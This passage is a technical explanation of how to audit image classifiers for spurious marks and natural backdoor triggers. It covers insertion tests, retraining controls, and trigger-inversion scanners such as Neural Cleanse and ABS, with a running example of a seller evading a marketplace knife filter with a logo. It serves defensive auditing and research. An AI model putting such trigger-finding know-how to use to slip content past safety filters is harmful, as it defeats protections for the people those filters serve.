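Both convolutional networks and transformers had frequency shortcuts on ImageNet, most of which corresponded to textures. The shortcuts helped on new test sets that kept the textures of photographs but hurt performance on sketches and other artistic versions, so a good score on new images doesn't prove that a model is free of shortcuts.

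This larger study counts a class as subject to shortcuts if the model recognises enough of that class's own filtered pictures. It doesn't also require the model's predictions for pictures of other classes to shift towards that class, so it is weaker evidence for an audit of triggers in that respect. The frequencies can also differ between searches. When Wang and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10's aeroplane class, they found strip-like patterns in different orientations. An auditor who wants a reusable trigger would have to choose one such pattern and test it.

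### Directions computed from ImageNet

Everything on the auditor's list so far is a property that somebody thought to measure. A direction computed from class averages needs no such list, as the experiment with MNIST's threes and sevens showed. For a dataset with many classes, the simplest version subtracts the average of all other pictures from the average of class k:

δₖ = E[x | y = k] − E[x | y ≠ k]

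Chance affects this calculation too. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average of 1,300 pictures then has a random error of 0.25 / √1,300, or about 0.007, at each pixel, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. But a 224 × 224 colour picture contains 150,528 values, so the errors combine into a pattern with a total length of about 0.007 × √150,528 = 2.7. If the auditor scales all directions to the same length before testing them, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the digits, a pattern of pure noise becomes as strong as a real one.

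One can check whether a pattern is noise by splitting the pictures of the class in half and computing the direction separately for each half. The two results should be similar if the difference is real and unrelated if it is noise. One can also compare the result with directions computed from shuffled labels, keeping each uploader's pictures together, as before. Otherwise, a background that one prolific uploader favours could be mistaken for a property of the class.

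Mandal and colleagues searched ImageNet for class-linked signals. They selected the signals and screened out chance links before measuring any effect on models. This order matters because a pattern chosen for its effect on a model would be much weaker evidence about the data. Their preprint, *Statistical Adversaries*, is from July 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

Blur and random noise also change a model's predictions. If they made the model label as many pictures "teapot" as a teapot signal did, the signal's link with teapots would not explain its effect. Their signals were more precise than these generic corruptions, which supports a specific link between signal and class. But the signals may still include legitimate evidence of the class, like the ghost digits from MNIST.

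The strength of the effects is less clear. In the abstract, the researchers describe them as direct and predictable but give no attack success rate. A signal could raise "teapot" from the 400th most likely label to the 12th on most pictures but hardly ever make it the first. The dataset would then influence the model, but the signal would not be a natural trigger.

Because the signals work across architectures, Mandal and colleagues attribute some vulnerabilities to the structure of the dataset. They recommend that audits treat spurious structure as a possible means of attack as well as a source of bias. Their explanation is plausible, especially since the search began with the data, but architectures can share weaknesses for other reasons. For example, most image networks respond strongly to texture. A more direct test would be to train the same architecture twice, once on the original images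 and once on a version without the link between the signal and the label. If the signal worked only on the first model, the dataset would be the likely cause.

By contrast, Jetley and colleagues computed their class-linked directions from a trained network. They moved each picture from another class to the nearest point where the network scored its original class and the target class equally, measured the curvature of the boundary between the two classes there, and averaged the results. The most strongly curved directions included the "stray gashes" mentioned earlier. Like a pattern from trigger inversion, such a direction may have no counterpart in the training pictures. An auditor could compare it with a direction computed from the dataset, and a close match would suggest that the network had learned that difference between the classes.

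*GuidedRay* (2026) describes an attack on models that output only their final label. The attack can use a reference picture of the target class to find a direction in which to alter another picture. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with 5,000 correctly classified pictures from each, these directions succeeded more often than directions from random pictures of other classes. Pictures of a class therefore contain information that helps an attacker even without access to the model's weights. The directions come from individual pictures rather than class statistics, so this result does not replicate *Statistical Adversaries*. The advantage may also have nothing to do with spurious features, because a reference picture of a teapot contains the teapot itself.

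## Testing whether a candidate signal changes predictions

A screen shows which marks a model could use, but only an insertion test shows whether a trained model responds to them. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) ran one on a skin lesion classifier. In one picture, adding a black frame raised the score for "malignant" from 0.1 to 0.89. On average, the frame changed the score of malignant lesions by about 31 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a ruler. Black frames usually don't cover any of the lesion, so the diagnosis should have stayed the same.

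### The insertion test

The auditor chooses the mark and the target class before the test, because otherwise they could report whichever of a thousand classes happened to gain the most. Suppose the mark is the agency's logo and the target class is "kettle". The auditor takes 1,000 pictures from outside the training data, none of which shows a kettle or the logo, and records the model's label and probabilities for each. The model labels 2 of them "kettle".

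The auditor then makes two altered copies of every picture. One copy gets the logo, at the size, position and opacity it has in the training data. The other gets a matched control, which is a change of the same size and visibility without the suspected link to the label. A good control would be another agency's logo that is equally common in every class. If there isn't one, the auditor can cut the kettle agency's logo into small squares and shuffle them, which preserves its colours and area. Trying several controls helps, since any one of them might also be linked to the label.

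Suppose the model calls 5 of the control copies and 180 of the logo copies kettles. The attack success rate is 180 / 1,000 = 18%, with a 95% interval of about 15.7 to 20.5% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). The excess over the control is (180 − 5) / 1,000, or 17.5 percentage points. Because both copies come from the same pictures, the uncertainty of the excess depends on the pictures that the two changes affect differently:

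standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In this formula, n is the number of pictures, b is the number whose prediction changes to kettle only with the logo, and c is the number whose prediction changes to kettle only with the control. If the 5 pictures that change with the control are all among the 180 that change with the logo, then b = 175 and c = 0, and the 95% interval for the excess is about 15.1 to 19.9 points. If none of them are, then b = 180 and c = 5, and the interval is almost the same.

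These intervals treat the pictures as independent. If the 1,000 pictures came from only twenty sellers, the real uncertainty could be much larger. The intervals also apply only to this trained model.

The logo is a fairly weak trigger at 18%, but a seller who submitted five knife listings with it would get about one past the filter. The auditor should count changes towards the target class separately from other changes. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023), which inserted frames, rulers and glasses into pictures, reports a "switched" count that combines changes in both directions. If an inserted mark changes ten predictions from benign to malignant and ten from malignant to benign, the count is 20, even though the mark doesn't favour either class overall.

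### If only the probability or rank rises

Suppose instead that the model still classifies only 5 of the logo copies as kettles, but the average probability of "kettle" rises from 0.5% to 8%, while the control leaves it at 0.6%. The model then responds to the logo specifically, but the logo isn't a trigger, because the attack success rate is 0.5%, no higher than with the control.

The response could still matter if the marketplace acts on probabilities instead of the top label, such as by sending every picture with a kettle probability above 5% to a separate queue. A rise in rank alone is weaker evidence because the probability may still be tiny.

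### Removing the mark from the target class

The insertion test measures how adding the logo to other pictures changes the model's predictions. To measure how much the model relies on the logo to recognise real kettles, the auditor takes new kettle pictures with the logo and fills the logo in with plausible background. As a control, the auditor fills in an equally large area in another corner. If the model recognises 190 of 200 kettles before any change, 188 with the control and 150 without the logo, removing the logo reduces the number recognised by 38 more than the control does, or 19 percentage points.

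Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, ran both tests on a mark that occurs naturally in the ISIC Archive, a public collection of skin lesion pictures. Coloured calibration patches appeared in 46% of the 19,298 benign pictures and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The team trained a VGG16 classifier on 80% of the pictures and used another network to replace patches in the test pictures with artificial skin, a technique called inpainting. Removing the patch raised the classifier's malignancy score for 99.7% of the benign pictures but changed the diagnosis for only 21.1%.

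Inserting patches had a much larger effect than removing them. Adding a patch to each of 361 malignant test pictures reduced the share that the classifier recognised as malignant from 88.6% to 19.1%. The two tests can differ this much because most benign lesions still looked benign without the patch. An auditor who had only removed patches would have underestimated their danger on malignant lesions.

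### Results that mislead

A mark can change a prediction by covering the object. Nauta and colleagues excluded 131 malignant pictures in which the inserted patch overlapped the lesion, though including them made no significant difference. When they filled the same area with artificial skin instead of a patch, the malignant score no longer dropped sharply, so the hidden pixels don't explain the result. But artificial skin is much less visible than a coloured patch, so this control doesn't show how the classifier would react to an equally bright object with no link to benign lesions. A matched control is especially important when there are only two classes, because any drop in the malignant score counts as a shift towards "benign".

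Editing software can also leave traces. If the auditor opens a JPEG, adds the logo and saves the file again, the logo copy has been compressed twice and the original only once. As the detectors of generated pictures showed, compression alone can push predictions towards one class. The auditor should therefore save the original, the control and the logo copy with the same software and settings, and check whether saving an unmarked picture again changes its label. *LANCE* (2023), which edits pictures by changing their captions and generating new versions, made a similar check by regenerating the test pictures without any intended edit, and found nearly the same accuracy as on the originals. It also used random caption changes as a baseline.

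Finally, the inserted thing may really be an instance of the target class. If the agency's logo is a small drawing of a kettle, a model may answer "kettle" because it recognises the drawing, even if it has never seen the logo before. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how much a change can achieve when it simply adds ordinary evidence for a class. For a linear model trained on clean data from two bell-shaped classes, their result is

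attack success rate = Φ(a − S)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. S measures how well separated the classes are, and a measures how far the change moves a picture towards the target class, both in units of the variation within a class. With S = 2, the model misclassifies 2.3% of unaltered pictures. A change with a = 2 raises that share to 50%, although no training picture contained a mark. Seddik and Seddik do not count this as a backdoor. Shuffling the kettle logo wouldn't settle the matter, because the result no longer shows a kettle. The auditor should also try a different drawing of a kettle.

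### Strength, position and realism

The auditor should first test the mark as it appears in the data, because that is the version the model could have learned. Other versions can behave differently. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) found that thin frames usually switched predictions from malignant to benign, while large frames usually did the opposite. Averaging over both could have made it look as if frames don't matter.

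An attacker can choose the signal strength and position that work best, so a security audit should test several combinations, each against a control of the same strength in the same position. As with links found in a screen, the auditor should pick the most effective combination using half of the images and measure its effect on the other half.

A pasted patch is easy to reproduce, and a seller with a copy of the logo would use one too. For an object in the scene, hard edges and the wrong lighting could affect the prediction, so a realistic insertion or a new photograph gives better evidence about ordinary use. Some properties, such as the view from which an X-ray is taken, can't be pasted in. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers on sets of chest X-rays with a deliberate bias in the view, then used an image generator to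 change the view of each test picture. As the bias grew, the AUC on the altered pictures fell towards chance, while the AUC on the originals declined more gradually. The test depends on the generator changing only the view and leaving signs of disease alone.

### Retraining without the marked pictures

An insertion test doesn't show where a model's response came from. As with the directions computed from ImageNet, the strongest test of the cause is to train the same architecture without the marked pictures and repeat the insertion.

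Removing the 300 kettle pictures with the logo also leaves fewer kettles in the training data, which might make the model less likely to answer "kettle" in general. The auditor should therefore train a comparison model with 300 unmarked kettle pictures removed instead. Each version also needs several runs, because the random starting weights and picture order can change the result. For example, if five models trained on all the data have success rates between 14 and 21%, and five trained without the logo pictures stay below 1%, chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

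Nauta and colleagues kept all their training pictures but replaced the coloured patches in them with artificial skin, then retrained the classifier. Removing patches from benign test pictures now changed only 0.6% of the diagnoses, down from 21.1%. But inserting patches into malignant pictures still changed 33.5%, down from 69.5%. If the runs are typical, the link between patches and benign lesions accounted for roughly 36 of the original 69.5 percentage points. Nauta and colleagues suggest the rest may come from the patches being unfamiliar to the retrained classifier. A researcher who ran only the insertion test on the first classifier would have attributed the whole effect to the link.

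They also kept the feature layers of a VGG16 pretrained on other images, as many developers do. Retraining then tests only what the model learned from the new dataset, so a response that remains could come from the earlier training data.

The retraining has to start from scratch or from a model that has never seen the marked pictures. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, 2022) took networks that had learned a mark and trained them for another 70 passes through the data without the marked pictures, but the networks still responded to the mark about as strongly as before. A mathematical approximation of deleting the pictures worked no better.

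A result for one architecture may not hold for another. Neuhaus and colleagues found that most of the spurious features they identified in ImageNet affected a wide range of classifiers, but they note that not every model picks up every correlation. An auditor clearing a dataset for general use should therefore test several architectures, while one checking a single product needs to test that product's model.

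### How few marked pictures are enough

Yang and colleagues measured how many marked pictures a network needs. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training pictures. They added a fixed pattern to between 1 and 5,000 pictures of one class (at most 1,000 for CIFAR-10) and left the labels alone, so the marked pictures had correct labels, as they would in a clean dataset. The patterns included three small patches and three patterns of random noise that covered the whole picture. The researchers trained five networks for each setting and computed a "spurious score", the share of test pictures x for which

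P(target | x with the pattern) − P(target | x) > 0.1

One to three pictures marked with the strongest noise pattern were enough to raise the score significantly on all three datasets. Small patches were harder to learn. When few pictures contained the largest of the three patches, the ResNets and VGG16 did not learn it on CIFAR-10, though simple fully connected networks did on the other two datasets. Across patterns, the score correlated closely with how much the pattern changed the pixels (0.84 to 0.98, depending on the dataset).

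The score counts rises in probability, so it isn't an attack success rate. Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy on marked pictures from other classes, which began to fall further once training included around 10 to 100 marked pictures. The strongest noise pattern lowered accuracy even for networks trained without it, so the test needs a comparison.

Their experiment with natural scenes did count labels. It used NICO++, a collection of photographs of sixty kinds of object in settings such as autumn, grass and dim light. The researchers removed one setting from the training data, then put back some pictures of a single class in that setting, such as aeroplanes in autumn. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and counted how many test pictures of other objects in the same setting were labelled as that class. Ten pictures significantly increased this count in five of nine trials, compared with models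 that had seen none. With 100 pictures, the increase was significant in every trial that used grass or dim light. No other class appeared in the chosen setting during training. The marketplace's logo also appears on nine pictures of other goods, so it might need more examples to have the same effect.

Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, went down to a single marked picture. They put a small letter A on one training picture, or the name "JOHN" on one chest X-ray, and measured how much the same mark raised the probability of that picture's class:

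| Dataset | Network | Training runs | Runs with a significant rise | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional network | 10 | 20% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 100 | 46% | 0.03 |
| CelebA (faces) | ResNet18 | 10 | 80% | 0.01 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | DenseNet121 | 10 | 60% | 0.007 |

An auditor who had trained only one CIFAR-10 network could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about the others. But most of the rises in probability are far too small to change many labels, and Hartley and colleagues measured them on pictures that already belonged to the class. They also don't describe any comparison networks trained without the mark. Even an unfamiliar letter would raise the probability of a class in some networks and lower it in others, so a significant rise in 46% of runs is weak evidence that the networks learned the mark from one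 picture.

### Why rarity is a poor safeguard

A linear model helps to explain how a rare mark can get a large weight. Yang and colleagues analysed one with two classes, labelled −1 and +1. When the mark is rare, adding it raises the model's output by approximately

σ² / (σ² + μ²) × r / (1 + r), where r = p × m² / τ²

Here p is the share of training pictures with the mark, m is the mark's strength, and τ is how much pictures ordinarily vary in the part that the mark changes. In the first fraction, which describes the object itself, μ is half the distance between the two classes and σ is the variation within each. This fraction is small when the object already makes the label obvious.

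Suppose a mark is 100 times as strong as the ordinary variation and appears on one picture in 10,000. Then r = 0.0001 × 100² = 1, and the mark has half of its maximum effect. A mark half as strong needs four times as many pictures to have the same effect. In a corner that is black in every other picture, the ordinary variation τ is zero, so even a tiny share of marked pictures produces the full effect. Yang and colleagues don't claim that the analysis carries over to neural networks, but an experiment by Hartley and colleagues fits it. They trained small networks on points with three coordinates, where the third was zero for all but one point. In 82.6% of runs, the network learned to use that one exception. When the researchers added random variation to the third coordinate, the share fell to 41.4%.

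Networks that learn features may need even weaker marks. Seddik and Seddik studied planted triggers, where the attacker also changes the labels. They found that when the number of marked pictures falls to a hundredth, a linear model needs a mark ten times as strong, while a simple model that learns a feature needs one only about three times as strong. Networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same advantage for feature learning. These ratios may not hold for natural marks, because the pictures that contain them have correct labels.

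The effect of a planted trigger depends on how many pictures carry it, but *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that the choice of pictures also matters, especially when few carry the trigger. A natural mark may likewise have more influence if it appears on pictures whose object is hard to recognise, because using the mark then reduces the model's training error more.

Test accuracy is little help in detecting any of this. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% for all the CIFAR-10 networks, which were trained with from 0 to 1,000 marked pictures. Once a model has learned a mark from ten pictures, an attacker can put that mark on every picture they submit. Rare marks can also reveal private information. Yang and colleagues cite a face classifier whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave "Tony Blair"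 a higher probability for anyone in front of a pink background, so an outsider could infer that such a picture was in the data.

A screen that drops every feature found on fewer than 20 pictures of a class could therefore miss some that a model has learned. Rare features that cover much of the picture, or that appear where other pictures are blank, are worth keeping and putting through insertion tests too.

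## Searching a trained model for triggers that nobody planted

An insertion test needs a candidate trigger, such as the agency's logo. An auditor who downloads a trained classifier often doesn't have the training images, so they can't search them for candidates. But they can still calculate how changing a pixel would affect the model's output. Trigger inversion uses these calculations to build a candidate from scratch. Researchers developed it to detect planted triggers, but it also finds triggers in clean models.

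### The search in Neural Cleanse

The best-known version comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*. The auditor needs the model and a set of correctly labelled pictures, which don't have to come from the training data. The method treats each class in turn as the target class and looks for the mask m and pattern d that make the following sum as small as possible, on average over the pictures:

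ℓ(yₜ, f(x')) + λ|m|

Here x' = (1 − m) * x + m * d is the stamped picture, and ℓ is the cross-entropy for the target label yₜ. The size |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so an opaque 4 × 4 patch has size 16 and a half-transparent one has size 8.

The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes patch size. Suppose a patch of size 100 gives an average loss of 0.05 and a patch of size 60 gives 0.40. With λ = 0.01, the totals (loss plus λ times size) are 1.05 and 1.00, so the search selects the smaller patch. With λ = 0.001, they are 0.15 and 0.46, so it selects the larger one.

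The search starts with arbitrary values for m and d. At each step it stamps the pictures, calculates the sum, and slightly changes every value in the mask and the pattern in the direction that lowers the sum. The model's weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures still get the target label. For each class, the search therefore ends with roughly the smallest trigger that works on almost every picture.

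If an attacker planted a 4 × 4 square for one class, that class never needs a trigger larger than 16, while the others may need one several times as large. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that stands out in this way. If sᵢ is the size of the trigger found for class i, the rule is

MAD = median of |sᵢ − median(s)|

anomaly index of class i = |sᵢ − median(s)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. The constant 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the trigger sizes follow a bell curve. The rule flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median size.

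Suppose the search on the marketplace's model returns a trigger of size 31 for kettles and sizes of 88, 92, 95, 97, 101, 104, 108, 112 and 120 for the other nine classes. The median size is 99. The distances from the median, from smallest to largest, are 2, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 21 and 68, and their median is 8. The index for kettles is 68 / (1.4826 × 8) = 5.7, so the rule flags kettles. The class with the trigger of size 120 has an index of 1.8, and the rule would not flag it anyway because its trigger is larger than the median.

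Wang and colleagues tested six models with planted triggers and the clean version of each. Every model with a planted trigger had a class with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but that doesn't follow from the formula. If the sizes follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary classes fall that far below the median by chance. A clean model with ten classes would then have roughly a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 1,283 classes would average about 29.

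One of the models with a planted trigger recognised 1,283 faces, and the rule flagged 23 people besides the attacker's target. It flagged none in the clean version, so the bell curve is only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues don't consider the extra flags a problem, because those classes are more vulnerable than the rest and the user should know about them. An auditor looking for natural triggers would probably agree.

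### What the outlier rule misses in a clean model

The rule compares a model's classes with each other, so it can't show that all of them are vulnerable. If every trigger in the marketplace example were a quarter as large, the indexes would stay the same. If all ten triggers had sizes between 20 and 24, a seller could push pictures into any class with a tiny patch, but the kettle class might not stand out. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Neural Cleanse found a trigger with a high success rate for any class, including classes nobody had poisoned. An auditor should therefore report the size and success rate for every class as well as the index.

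The 99% target also makes Neural Cleanse miss weaker triggers. In the earlier example of an insertion test, adding the agency's logo made the model classify 18% of pictures of other products as kettles. Neural Cleanse wouldn't return the logo unaltered, because it would have to enlarge or alter the pattern until the model classified almost every picture as a kettle. So even if it finds only a large trigger for kettles, there could still be a natural mark that works on one picture in five.

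A trigger found in this way may also look different from the mark the model learned. When Wang and colleagues searched models with simple planted squares, the results appeared in the right place but were often smaller or had different colours. In a face recognition model, the planted square had a size of 576, and the search returned a pattern of size 171. The mismatch was worse in two models whose attacker had designed the trigger around particular neurons (the model's internal units). In one of them, the planted square had a size of 3,481, and the search found a pattern of size 311 in another part of the picture. The search penalises size, so it removes pixels that the model doesn't need, and the model may also respond to patterns other than the one in its training data. If a search on a clean model returns a pale smudge in the lower right corner, the agency's logo is a reasonable guess,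 but the auditor would have to test the logo itself.

Finally, the random starting values can affect the result. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a yellow rectangle as a trigger for "airplane" in a CIFAR-10 model and ran Neural Cleanse on that class. Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of producing something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of producing a wing-like pattern. For "deer", it produced something like an antler. Running the search several times shows whether a result is stable, but a stable result can still be an ordinary feature of the class.

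### Stimulating one neuron at a time

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) first searches the model for neurons that could carry a trigger. It runs the model on a picture, picks one neuron, and holds the other neurons in the same layer at their original values. It then raises and lowers the chosen neuron's value and records the score of every class. A neuron is suspicious if some range of values pushes one class far above the others, whatever the picture shows.

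For each neuron and class, ABS takes the smallest rise in the class's score over all the pictures, because a trigger should work on any picture. It then ranks the neurons by the gap between the class with the largest such rise and the class with the second largest. A neuron that responds to wheels, for example, might raise the scores of both "car" and "truck", so its gap would be small.

There may be no picture that can produce the high value set by hand, so for the top ten candidates, ABS searches for a small patch that activates the neuron strongly while changing the rest of the layer as little as possible. It then stamps the patch on other pictures and counts how many get the target label. This method needs only one picture per class and avoids a separate search for each class, which matters for models with thousands of classes. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse had not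 finished after 96 hours on a model that recognised 2,622 faces.

The team tested 177 models with planted triggers and 144 clean ones. Patches for the planted triggers usually succeeded on 90 to 100% of the pictures, but patches also reached 80% on some clean CIFAR-10 models. The 80% figure is rough because the test used one picture per class, so each CIFAR-10 score rests on at most ten pictures. Two of the patches for clean models made them label pictures as deer, and both patches looked like antlers. Liu and colleagues explain that most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the models had learned a strong link between antlers and deer without anyone planting it. They suggest checking whether such a pattern appears in ordinary pictures of the target class.

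Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 face classifiers from a public collection without knowing whether anyone had tampered with them. A patch made one model assign 88.1% of 1,000 test pictures to the age group 25 to 32. The model was about as accurate as the other age models, but the patches found for those models reached only 11 to 57%. Liu and colleagues call this model suspicious, "or at least faulty", but the scan alone couldn't show which. The highest rate among the gender classifiers, 85.9% for "female", is less striking because a patch that did nothing would score about 50% on a balanced test set, and several of the other gender models were close behind.

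### A search of 54 clean models

Neural Cleanse and ABS are used mainly to find planted triggers, and natural ones complicate that search. Tao and colleagues looked specifically for natural triggers. They downloaded 40 image classifiers, half trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10, and 14 language models. Their 2022 preprint gives the total as 56, although the counts in its description of the set-up add up to 54.

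They took known attacks as a guide. For each type of planted trigger, they searched the clean models for a natural trigger of the same type. The search adjusts the function g that alters the picture, so as to minimise

E[L(f(g(x)), yₜ) + k × (Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) / β)ᵇ]

The first term rewards the target class, as in Neural Cleanse. The second penalises the distance Φ between the original and altered pictures, measured on the description h. The penalty has weight k, β is the largest distance allowed, and b is greater than 1, so the penalty rises steeply near the limit. With b = 4, the penalty is about 0.06k at half the allowed distance, k at the limit, and 16k at twice the limit.

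For pixel changes, g is the stamping formula, except that the mask and pattern may depend on the picture. For style changes, an existing network converts the picture into internal features, one adjustable layer alters them, and another network turns the altered features back into a picture.

Tao and colleagues sort image triggers into four classes, according to what the limit applies to. In Class I it is the number of changed pixels, in Class II the overall size of the change, in Class III the largest change to any one pixel, and in Class IV the change in features such as colour or texture. The results for the 20 CIFAR-10 models were as follows:

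| Class | Type of trigger | Average success rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Patch | 88.31% | 75.89%, 95.54% |
| I | Patch whose look and place depend on the picture | 83.58% | 59.10%, 97.96% |
| I | Pixel pattern generated for each picture | 57.73% | 37.46%, 82.08% |
| I | Composite, half of another picture | 99.95% | 99.86%, 100% |
| II | Slight warping | 31.50% | 18.90%, 46.38% |
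| II | Faint, noise-like pattern | 95.53% | 73.45%, 99.60% |
| III | Half-transparent overlay | 86.39% | 61.34%, 99.91% |
| III | Reflection, as if on glass | 79.72% | 60.47%, 91.89% |
| III | Stripes | 68.65% | 39.32%, 86.31% |
| IV | Colour filter | 67.99% | 29.51%, 94.41% |
| IV | Generated "sunrise" style | 89.78% | 74.12%, 98.08% |

These rates include the whole test set, a tenth of which already belongs to the target class. If all of those pictures keep their label, the average patch changed the label of (88.31 − 10) / 90 = 87% of the other pictures, which is close to the uncorrected rate. Warping changed only 24%. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural triggers of the warping type don't exist, because such twists don't occur in the real world. The rates are also the highest they found among five or six randomly chosen target classes, so a typical class would probably be somewhat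 less vulnerable.

Patches provide the most convincing evidence. The VGG16 patch described earlier covered only 0.9% of the picture, yet it sent 93.82% of ImageNet's validation pictures to one class. Only 0.1% of the pictures belonged to that class, since ImageNet has a thousand classes. Tao and colleagues argue that this patch is easier to exploit than the planted one, which covered 4.6%. However, they had optimised the natural patch to be small, whereas an attacker had simply chosen the planted one. Wang and colleagues found that a search can sometimes shrink a planted trigger to less than a tenth of its size.

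The composites are much weaker evidence because adding half of another picture to an image can justify a different label. They count as triggers here only because the search allowed triggers up to the size of their planted counterparts, and the planted composite covers half the picture.

Tao and colleagues count 315 natural triggers in the 54 models. When they ran existing scanners on the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS 53 and Pixel 65. All of these belonged to Class I, as expected from scanners that look for patches, so the gap between 65 and 315 partly reflects how many types of trigger each search covered. The total also includes composites and depends on how many target classes the team tried. It shows that natural triggers are common in clean models, but there may be fewer separate defects than triggers, since a patch and an overlay may exploit the same weakness.

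Training against adversarial examples didn't reliably prevent natural triggers. Five ResNet-50 models were trained to resist image changes of different sizes, and patches still succeeded more than 70% of the time on those with weaker protection. On the most strongly protected model, a working patch had to be much larger than the size limit, but the model classified only 56.13% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 75.80% for a normal model. Style triggers didn't consistently become less effective as protection increased. They succeeded 20% of the time on one model and 60% on another with stronger protection.

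### Triggers made of frequencies

Tao and colleagues also searched for a type of trigger that, as far as they knew, nobody had planted before. They limited how much the trigger could change a picture's Fourier transform. The search found a trigger that sent pictures to one chosen class in all 20 CIFAR-10 models, with an average success rate of 89.40%. It mostly changed the high frequencies and looked like raindrops or ripples on water.

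The trigger changed an otherwise intact picture, which addresses a gap left by the frequency shortcuts described earlier. But it came from optimising against models, whereas the earlier work by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues calculated an average spectrum for each class from the data. An auditor with access to CIFAR-10 could compare the trigger with the average spectrum of its target class. If pictures of that class are unusually strong at the frequencies the trigger adds, the models may have learned them from the dataset. Otherwise, the trigger may exploit the way convolutional networks handle fine texture.

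### Is the dataset the cause?

Tao and colleagues conclude that natural triggers come mainly from the dataset, with smaller contributions from architecture and training. Their main evidence is that triggers transfer between models. They optimised four triggers on three CIFAR-10 models at once (a VGG13, a ResNet18 and a GoogLeNet) and tested them on five others, where most success rates were above 70%. The weakest trigger, a style change meant to work on every class, still affected about half of the test set on three of those five.

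This rules out the idea that each trigger is an accident of one model's weights. The researchers found further evidence against that idea when they retrained a ResNet18 from scratch several times, changing one setting each time, such as the learning rate or batch size. The old triggers were sometimes weaker but generally still worked.

The eight networks in the transfer test shared a dataset, but they were also all convolutional, so they all built up their answers from small local patterns. Searching over three of them at once also favours triggers that don't depend on the details of one design. High transfer to a fourth convolutional network could therefore come from a spurious mark in CIFAR-10, a weakness common to convolutional networks, or both.

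Tests across architectures show that a network's design affects how well a trigger works on it. Triggers optimised on two VGG networks worked well on other VGGs but, with one exception, much less well on ResNets and DenseNets trained on the same dataset. The exception was a patch designed to make networks classify pictures of one particular class as another. Tao and colleagues reasonably take its wide transfer as a sign that it depends on the data. They also argue that a search over a diverse set of networks would produce triggers that work on all of them, and that this too points to the dataset. However, such a search would look for whatever the networks have in common, which need not be a flaw in the data.

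They also trained three models on random 80% subsets of the training data. Triggers from each model succeeded on the other two between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time, and all of them consisted mainly of blue pixels. This is weak evidence that the triggers come from the dataset, because two random 80% subsets share, on average, 80% of their pictures. The experiment shows that the triggers survive small changes in the data, which would be expected even if the data played no special role. The blue pixels would be a more useful clue, because the models may have learned blue as evidence of the target class if its training pictures contain far more blue than those of the source class.

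The study included only one transformer, a vision transformer (ViT) trained on CIFAR-10. Triggers found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on the ViT, even though both models were trained on the same dataset, but triggers found on the ViT sometimes worked on the ResNet-50. One trigger for making a model classify class 5 images as class 3, which in CIFAR-10's usual numbering means dogs as cats, succeeded 80.40% of the time on the ViT and 72.40% on the ResNet-50. The researchers found that the ViT's triggers showed features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's looked like random pixels.

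Tao and colleagues use this to explain why one trigger transferred and the other didn't. It also weakens their suspicion that spurious features cause the triggers. If a trigger transfers because it looks like part of a cat, then the data caused it only in the sense that both models learned from them what cats look like. The ViT trigger is more like the antlers than the agency's logo. The random-looking pattern is more likely to be a shortcut, but it didn't transfer between the two designs.

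None of these experiments showed that a trigger appears as a mark in the training pictures. To test the dataset explanation more directly, one could train the same architecture on two collections with the same classes but different photographers and suppliers. If a trigger found in a model trained on the first collection fails on models trained on the second, something particular to the first collection is probably responsible. If it works equally well on models trained on either collection, it more likely reflects the architecture or the real appearance of the class. One could also search the target class for pictures that contain the pattern and run the retraining test described earlier.

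The evidence indicates that models trained on the same data share many weaknesses, especially if their designs are similar. Some of these weaknesses may come from spurious marks, but transfer between models alone can't show how many.

### Why an attacker need not care

In reply to doubts about the cause, Tao and colleagues argue that natural and planted triggers are equally dangerous because attackers can exploit both equally well. They compare natural triggers with faults in ordinary software. Some security holes are deliberate and many more are programmers' mistakes, but an intruder can use either.

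This argument is largely right for somebody deciding whether to use a model. If a patch covering 0.9% of a picture defeats the marketplace's knife filter, the filter is unsafe whether the cause is a supplier's logo, the architecture or a dishonest contractor. The argument also applies to triggers made of genuine class features, if they are small enough that a person would still see a knife.

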